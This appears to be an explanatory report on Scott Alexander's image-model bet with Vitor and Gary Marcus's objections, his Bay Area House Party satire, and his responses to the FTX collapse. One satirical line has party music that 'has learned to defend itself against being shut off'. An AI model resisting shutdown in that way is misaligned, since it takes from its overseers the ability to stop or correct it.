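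The fourth and fifth forecasts each add a condition to the one before. Alexander therefore gave a 60% chance that AGI would either need another paradigm shift or come from somewhere else. His disagreement with Marcus was narrower than the tone of the posts suggests. They mostly disagreed about how confident anyone could be that scaling would fail.

### The bet with Vitor

Alexander made the bet with Vitor, a pseudonymous reader who had objected to the optimism of the stained-glass post, not with Marcus. Vitor thought that drawing such scenes correctly required a real model of the world, and that doing so might be as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander first offered to bet on the raven picture alone, but Vitor asked that the bet require success on three out of five varied prompts.

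The other four prompts were an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, and pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. On 1 June 2025 they would give each prompt to the best available model ten times. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one image that was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement. The data-labelling company Surge AI later gave the stake as $3,000, but under the terms in the original comment thread, the loser pays $100.

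Alexander claimed victory that September in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), reporting that Google's Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because the substitution had made that prompt harder. Another Google model, PARTI, got two prompts right and a third on the eleventh image, one past the limit, while Stable Diffusion got none right.

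In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) objected strongly, comparing Imagen to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's posture. He complained that Alexander had used only five prompts, allowed ten attempts at each, done no statistics, and picked the best of several models. He argued that a proper test already existed in Winoground, whose 1,600 items include pairs of captions with the same words in a different order. People scored about 90% on it, while none of the models its creators tested did much better than chance. In *Open Thread 242* (2022), Alexander denied that Google had tricked him, since he had begged for someone to run his prompts. He still considered the result "some evidence" for scaling, but accepted Marcus's point that five examples can show only a little.

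The early claim failed because only the cat clearly passed when Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the images. Nine of them accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because the supposed bell looked like a globe and might not have been attached to the tail. None of them thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. In a separate comparison, raters preferred DALL-E 2 to Imagen on two of the five prompts, so it was unclear how much progress Imagen represented. Alexander withdrew his claim and wrote "Sorry to Vitor and others" in his retraction, which is preserved in Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen*, a page in an archive of the blog.

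| Images made | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1/5 | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | Surge AI's raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Alexander alone |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5/5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

The 2023 ACX contest asked whether an image model would win the bet by the end of that year, to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI. Alexander reports that prediction-market users gave this a 62% chance. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community prediction of 90%, from 85 forecasters. It didn't happen, so under the contest's log loss a 90% forecast lost 2.30 points and a 62% forecast lost 0.97.

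In Surge AI's second test, DALL-E 3 passed on the cat and the farmer, and two of its astronaut pictures came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but people who had not seen the prompt took the lipstick for a cherry or a tongue. If Chen had accepted either picture, the result would have been a win instead of a loss, so the forecasters may have misjudged his strictness as much as the technology.

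The December 2024 result also depended on the grader. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Imagen 3 with four of the five prompts, based on only four images per prompt. Alexander credited it with three because he couldn't see any lipstick on the fox. He was unable to reach Chen for a ruling and waited for the deadline.

ChatGPT 4o's images were much less open to dispute. Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that it got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that he had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

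Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had treated him. In *Open Thread 390* (2025), Alexander apologised for changing the terms, claiming victory, retracting the claim and announcing the final result, all without consulting Vitor. The apology contradicts his victory post, in which he said that the two had agreed to use robots instead of people. The change made no difference to the result, because 4o could draw people. But Vitor would probably have won a two-year bet, based on the results that Surge AI judged.

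### What the terms measured

Marcus was right that ten attempts per prompt made the test easy. Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of success on every image, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting at least one image right out of ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

At *p* = 6.7% this is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.5. A model with an even chance on each of five prompts also has an even chance of passing three or more. So a model that got 14 images out of 15 wrong could win the bet about half the time. This calculation is original to this report and based on the bet's terms; neither Alexander nor Surge AI published it.

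The assumption of equal chances was badly wrong. DALL-E 3 got nine of ten cat pictures and two of ten farmer pictures right, but none of the other 30, for an overall rate of 22%. A model with a 22% chance on every prompt would have won the bet more than 99% of the time. In practice the bet tested whether a model could handle three different kinds of scene at all, and showed little about how reliably it could do so.

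The easy terms matter less for 4o, which succeeded on all five first attempts. A model with a 6.7% success rate would do that about once in 740,000 sets of five. But the bet Marcus had offered on GPT-4 had the opposite weakness, because he needed only to find plenty of failures. Alexander needed only a few successes, so a model that was often right and often wrong could have met both men's terms for winning.

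### Marcus's objections in 2025

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet. But he objected that the five prompts had been public for three years, so OpenAI could have trained on them or on examples made to resemble them. He also accused Alexander of presenting a win on a narrow bet as proof that image models had mastered compositionality.

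To show the difference, Marcus asked 4o to draw a row of five figures on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. It failed on four consecutive attempts. In the first, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus blamed the design of language models, predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and invited Alexander to bet on something harder.

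Alexander answered the charge of contamination by pointing out that 4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus himself had supplied an example, a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee, which 4o had drawn correctly. So memorised prompts are unlikely to explain the result.

His other objection was stronger. Alexander's victory post opens by describing the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", which is far more than the terms required. But Alexander reports a failure in the same post. He had asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper about his victory, while a raven on its shoulder held a key, and 4o couldn't get everything right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He admitted that he couldn't prove the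 comparison, and that the model has the prompt available the whole time. He expected the problem to go away once AI could plan a picture, draw part of it, check the prompt and continue.

### Image models in 2026

Part of that has happened. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a thinking mode that, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, plans the composition and works out how the elements relate in space before drawing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared one of its pictures, in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican that rides a bicycle. The astronaut has toes that can grip, but the figures are stacked in the right order. This fits Alexander's prediction well, but it is weaker evidence for scaling alone, because OpenAI added a planning step as well as improving the model.

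Image models were beginning to handle short prompts even before that. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports results on GenEval, a test of whether models draw the right objects with the right number, colour and position. The best model scored 0.85 out of 1 on position, where the older FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.22. OpenAI's earlier GPT Image 1 scored 0.84 overall but only 0.61 on giving each object its own properties, such as putting the lipstick on the fox rather than the astronaut.

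Long prompts are much harder. Li et al. (2026), in *Easier Painting than Thinking*, tested 38 models on 1,080 prompts, with about a dozen details to check in each, and found that the models still struggled with scenes that had many parts. A model that gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all twelve right in only about 28% of its pictures. Failures on crowded scenes are therefore compatible with Alexander's view that the remaining gap is one of degree.

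*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) sides with Marcus, arguing that scaling cannot close the gap, partly because training data almost never describe what is absent from a picture. That may be why a bicycle with no wheels is so difficult to generate. The paper came out a month before Images 2.0, whose planning step might count as some of the progress in reasoning it calls for.

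The new model still makes the kind of mistakes Marcus collects. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus found an impressive bicycle diagram that labelled the rear brake as part of the frame and a gear as the rear brake. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, the blogger Will Keleher asked for a spider without its left front leg and got one missing a different leg. In August 2026, Language Log still complained about wrong labels on AI-made diagrams in *AI image (mis)labelling*. Marcus's prediction has held so far, with a year left to run.

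## Bay Area satire and the FTX collapse, May to November 2022

Many of the people who follow these arguments live around San Francisco and go to the same parties. In May 2022 Alexander began making fun of those parties with *Every Bay Area House Party*, a short story in the second person. "You" can't stand the music and wander from room to room, asking guests what they do and meeting three who have quit jobs at Google.

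### The jokes

The first guest, Bob, has founded a company that sells war insurance. The narrator objects that a single war would bring in all the claims at once. Bob explains that he sells war insurance to tourist attractions and an equal amount of peace insurance to military contractors. If he sells $1 billion of each, he pays out $1 billion whether or not there is a war, and he makes a profit if the premiums add up to more than that. Then he mentions that Iran's supreme leader has just bought a $10 billion policy, and that he can't say which kind. The sale leaves his policies unbalanced, and the customer has some say in whether there is a war, but Bob is too pleased with his growth to notice the problem.

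Sara works on "sn-risks", where "sn" stands for steppe nomads. The term plays on effective altruists' names for threats to humanity's survival (x-risks) and risks of suffering on a vast scale (s-risks). She counts past invasions, gives the share of the world's population that Genghis Khan and Tamerlane killed, and calculates that the next horde is more than 50 years overdue. When you suggest that modern technology has solved the problem, she answers that it will make the next invasion worse. The joke is that her argument has the right form, with base rates and death tolls, but is about a threat that isn't real. Much of it could come from a serious report if it were about pandemics instead of nomads.

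Characters in the satire find funding easily. Wind, an artist and philosopher, lies on beaches until nearly dead of dehydration, because pilot whales strand themselves and may be smarter than people. The investor Peter Thiel backs Wind, Sara and the founder of a party app. By the third time, the narrator guesses that Thiel is the backer before being told, which alarms the founder, who thought it was a secret.

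Her app would scale up a trick she uses to fill her own parties. She tells celebrities that Elon Musk is coming, waits for them to accept, and then announces that he has cancelled. The host of this party has hired about half his guests through a different service. Another guest's cryptocurrency, ViraCoin, also relies on hype, since people earn it by praising it on Twitter. That guest promises that once ViraCoin is big enough, it will also reward people for praising charities.

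The satire includes one joke about AI. You ask the host to turn the music down, but it gets louder, and you realise that it "has learned to defend itself against being shut off". You regret that nobody listened to Yudkowsky.

The story became a series, and later instalments dealt more with AI. In the ninth, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) carried in January, San Franciscans party because companies now grade AI models on how well they throw parties. A tenth, *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party*, followed. LessWrong users also wrote imitations. In *Every Every Bay Area House Party Bay Area House Party*, the narrator wears an amulet that reads "Allergic to Talking About AI". In *Every Bay Area “Walled Compound”*, davekasten moved the format to a conference venue in Berkeley.

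In the original story, Sara says her grant did not come from "Open Philanthropy or Future Fund or any of those people". The FTX Future Fund was then an obvious place to apply for a grant, but by the end of the year it had no money. A guest in *Even More Bay Area House Party*, the third instalment, wears a T-shirt from the FTX Risk Management Department.

### The collapse

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which had been using FTX customers' deposits. In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money. They took out about $5 billion before FTX stopped paying, according to *Sadly FTX*, an account of the collapse on the EA Forum. Binance, a larger rival, provisionally agreed to buy FTX but backed out after looking at its books. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A year later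 a jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He was appealing in December 2025, and Scene Wiki's *SBF* records a comment Alexander made that month. Alexander thought an early release was unlikely, since prediction markets put the chance of a pardon at 15% and only 5–10% of such appeals succeed.

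Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist in business. In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews writes that Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, both came to utilitarianism young and joined the movement as a result. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had suggested to Bankman-Fried that he could do the most good by getting rich and giving the money away.

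Some of the money went to the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. Alexander wrote that Bankman-Fried had given it $1 billion, but that was the most the fund hoped to spend in its first year, and it paid out far less. It funded AI safety research groups and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its forecasts of AI risk. Scene Wiki's *Sam Bankman-Fried* also lists $2 million for a forecasting centre in London and $1 million for Manifold, the site that supplied most of the market prices in the 2022 ACX contest. Bankman-Fried separately invested early in the AI company Anthropic.

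### Alexander's own trust in FTX

Alexander put his main statement in *Open Thread 250*, one of his weekly posts for reader comments, two days after the bankruptcy. He suspected that he chose an open thread because a real post would have made the news feel real.

Alexander had never taken money from FTX as an organisation, but in January 2021 Bankman-Fried and a few employees had bought subscriptions to the blog "at way above sticker price". He now set that money aside for charities that the collapse had hurt. He had also helped the FTX Foundation find charities to support, and had turned down payment for it. He had never met or communicated with Bankman-Fried, but around 2018 he had been friendly with another senior person at FTX or Alameda, who had seemed remarkably kind. He now found it implausible that this person had not known about the fraud.

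Alexander had no money in FTX, but he admitted that he would have kept some there if he had had a reason to, and that he would have told people to trust the company if they had asked. He told readers to "lower your opinion of me accordingly."

Alexander was most worried about the charities. FTX had asked them what they could do with two or ten times as much money, and told them to go ahead. Some had already spent grants they might now have to return. He offered to put donors in touch with charities close to collapse, expecting to fill only a few percent of the funding gap. A week later, in *Open Thread 251*, he reported that he had done what he planned to do.

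He also welcomed prediction markets on whether people he trusted were committing fraud. If anyone stayed above 33%, he would cut ties or explain publicly why not. One reader pointed out that a fraudster could bet heavily on his own honesty one year and commit fraud the next. The markets' creator soon deleted them because some people had taken the idea too seriously.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

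Alexander told effective altruists to stop blaming themselves for missing the warning signs. He argued that an AI researcher who looked FTX up online before accepting $5,000 could hardly have done better than the professionals who had trusted the company. These included people in finance, whose job is to work out which financial companies are worse than they look, and people whose job is to catch fraud. By his account, a leading group of investigative reporters had taken $5 million from Bankman-Fried, Democrats in Congress had taken $40 million, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had been preparing to treat him as the respectable face of crypto.

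MacAskill, who had been an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, was harder on himself. In *A personal statement on FTX* he described "self-hatred for falling for this deception".

Alexander's defence works well for the researcher with the $5,000 grant but less well for the movement's leaders, who had tied its reputation to one man. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer argued that allegations of shady conduct against Bankman-Fried were apparently easy to find. She was struck that people who made it "their obsession to think about tail risks" had made their own cause depend on a gambler. She did not think utilitarianism or concern for the far future was the root of the problem.

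The comparison with investors is also flawed, because a venture capital fund that expects some of its many companies to fail can absorb the loss of FTX more easily than a charity that hired staff on the promise of one donor's money. Anyone could have seen that a three-year-old crypto exchange might go bust, even without detecting fraud. In *Scott Alexander on Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX and Effective Altruism*, a discussion of Alexander's statement on the forum The Motte, one user thought professional investors should meet a higher standard than charities accepting gifts. That seems right for checking a company's accounts, but charities are still responsible for planning for the loss of a donor.

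In *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that the people around the Future Fund could predict existential risks to humanity. Hardly any of them had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, and risks to humanity are far more complex and distant.

Alexander later parodied this kind of reasoning with an imaginary news story about a climatologist wounded in a mass shooting. In the story, the man's failure to foresee a shooting in his own neighbourhood becomes a reason to doubt his forecasts for 2200. EA Forum users argued over whether the parody was fair. One said a closer comparison would be a climate institute that builds its headquarters on a flood plain without insurance. Another replied that effective altruists had not made a bad forecast about FTX, because they had never asked the question.

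That reply defends their forecasts about AI, which depend on different evidence, but it is only slightly reassuring. Forecasting contests score people only on questions somebody thought to ask. If a whole community can overlook a question that affects it so directly, Cowen has a point about its management and some reason to suspect that its list of threats to humanity also has gaps.

### Ends, means and double-or-nothing

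Some people asked whether EA approved of doing wrong to raise money for good causes. Alexander answered that its leading writers had rejected this for years. MacAskill had written in 2017 that taking a seriously harmful job to donate the earnings is almost always a mistake. Yudkowsky had argued that people deceive themselves so easily that someone who cares about consequences should refuse to reason that the end justifies the means. Alexander's own rule, also from 2017, was to obey the law first, then ordinary morality, and only then try to improve the world. He said this was simply rule utilitarianism, the old view that people do the most good by following rules that work well in general.

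Another theory was that FTX collapsed because of Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk. Someone who thinks that twice as much money always does twice as much good should accept every chance to bet everything on a 51% chance of doubling it, because each bet raises the expected total by 2%. After ten bets, the expected total is 1.22 times the original sum, but the chance of having any money left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. Under the Kelly formula, which investors use to avoid this kind of ruin, the same person would stake only 2% of the money on the first bet. A later ACX post says Bankman-Fried refused to follow the formula, "with predictable results".

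Alexander thought no one should even consider such bets unless they were following the moral rules. He gave two further objections. One was that charity has diminishing returns, since the first dollar goes to a superb lobbying group and the ten-billionth to a hopeless one. He would have preferred the charities to keep the FTX money they had rather than take a 50% chance of ten times as much and a 50% chance of nothing. This is a strong claim, because it means that ten times the money would do less than twice as much good.

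His other objection was that people who lose everything rarely accept it. They panic and look for unethical ways to escape, so losing the bet is much worse than ending up with zero. Alexander said this now seemed obvious, but that he would not have thought of it before the collapse. It fits what happened at FTX better than the argument about returns does, because the losses fell on customers who had never agreed to the bet. But he was reluctant to make philosophy the main explanation. Hundreds of crypto projects had turned out to be frauds without philosophy playing a part, and he expected ordinary human vices to matter at least as much.

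### Dopamine and gambling

Within days Alexander wrote a second post, *The Psychopharmacology Of The FTX Crash*, about reports that drugs had affected Bankman-Fried's judgement. The evidence was thin. A blog had repeated an employee's claim that Bankman-Fried wore a stimulant patch, and a Twitter user thought a photograph of his desk showed the wrapper of one, sold as Emsam. Alexander thought Bankman-Fried was probably using Emsam.

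Emsam contains selegiline, a drug for depression and Parkinson's disease. Selegiline blocks an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, which leaves more dopamine in the brain. Dopamine is involved in movement, attention, and how people respond to rewards and risks, so a drug that raises it to treat a tremor can also have other effects. Some patients on Parkinson's drugs start gambling compulsively.

Alexander cited two studies of how common this is. One found it in about 8% of patients on Parkinson's drugs, but none of its 17 gamblers took selegiline. The other gave a range of 2.2% to 7%, and the only one of its 15 gamblers on selegiline also took drugs more likely to be responsible. He found a single published case that clearly pointed to selegiline, and concluded that the rate for selegiline was probably well below 2–8%. That is plausible, but the counts alone can't establish it. If few patients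 in the studies took selegiline, few of the gamblers would have been taking it even if it were as risky as the other drugs.

He also thought a yes-or-no question about addiction might overlook smaller changes in attitude to risk. One case report describes a married 54-year-old pastor who began gambling large sums every day after starting another Parkinson's drug. It must take a large change to turn a pastor into a gambler, but a much smaller change might make a crypto trader take worse bets.

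The photograph also seemed to show adrafinil, which the body converts into the stimulant modafinil. Modafinil slows the reabsorption of dopamine, so the two drugs might strengthen each other. Alexander guessed that the combination would not affect risk-taking much more than either drug alone, and he stressed that nobody knew whether Bankman-Fried took them together.

He concluded that the drugs may have had some small effect, but probably less than people on Twitter believed. Many people on Wall Street take stimulants without behaving as FTX did. Depending on the dose, which he didn't know, the drugs could have been irrelevant or the main cause of the disaster. Their effect also depended on sleep, since people taking stimulants may try to live on two hours a night.

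The post also criticised FTX's company psychiatrist for discussing Bankman-Fried's personality with the *New York Times*. Some readers asked whether Alexander was breaking the same professional norm. He replied that he had written about side effects, not character, but conceded that others might care less about the distinction. The distinction is narrow, since the post opens by asking what medication Bankman-Fried was taking.

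### What the movement should learn

A year later, Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* weighed the scandal against the movement's achievements. He estimated that EA had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria. He called its failures "comparatively minor" and said he wasn't sure that FTX and the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive cancelled out saving even one life.

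The forecaster Eli Lifland replied on the EA Forum, under a link to the essay posted by Pablo (2023). He called the remark about one life silly, given the size of the losses and the value that governments normally put on a life. US regulators use around $10 million. An ACX guest review put FTX's debts at no less than $3.1 billion, which would equal some 300 lives if none of it were repaid. That supports Lifland's objection about one life, but also Alexander's claim about 200,000.

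Lifland's other objection is harder to answer. The 200,000 lives saved are about 0.0025% of the people alive. Many effective altruists put AI first, and by their standards a scandal that raised the risk of human extinction by more than 0.0025 percentage points would outweigh all those lives. He also worried that FTX was a symptom of deeper problems in the movement. Another user complained that the essay listed small successes, such as a few hundred kidney donations, but only the largest failures.

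In January 2024 Alexander argued in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* that the effective altruism movement had learned too much from FTX. After the collapse, people told effective altruists to denounce a deceptive chief executive even without proof, and to favour strong boards. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back, people told them never to accuse a chief executive without proof, and that strong boards are dangerous. Alexander agreed that the movement had "screwed up both times", but thought good judgement comes from looking at many cases.

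His mathematical example is about pandemics that start with a laboratory leak. Someone who thinks the chance of such a pandemic in a given decade is equally likely to be 10% or 33% should estimate it at about 21%. Learning that Covid leaked from a laboratory should raise that estimate only to 27.5%.

But the change is small because this person already took the danger seriously. Someone who was 95% sure that the chance was 1%, and gave the other 5% to a chance of 33%, would start with an estimate of 2.6% and raise it to 21% after one leak. Alexander acknowledges that people should change their minds a great deal after an event they thought nearly impossible. He says he would have kept his money in FTX, so this exception applies to him.
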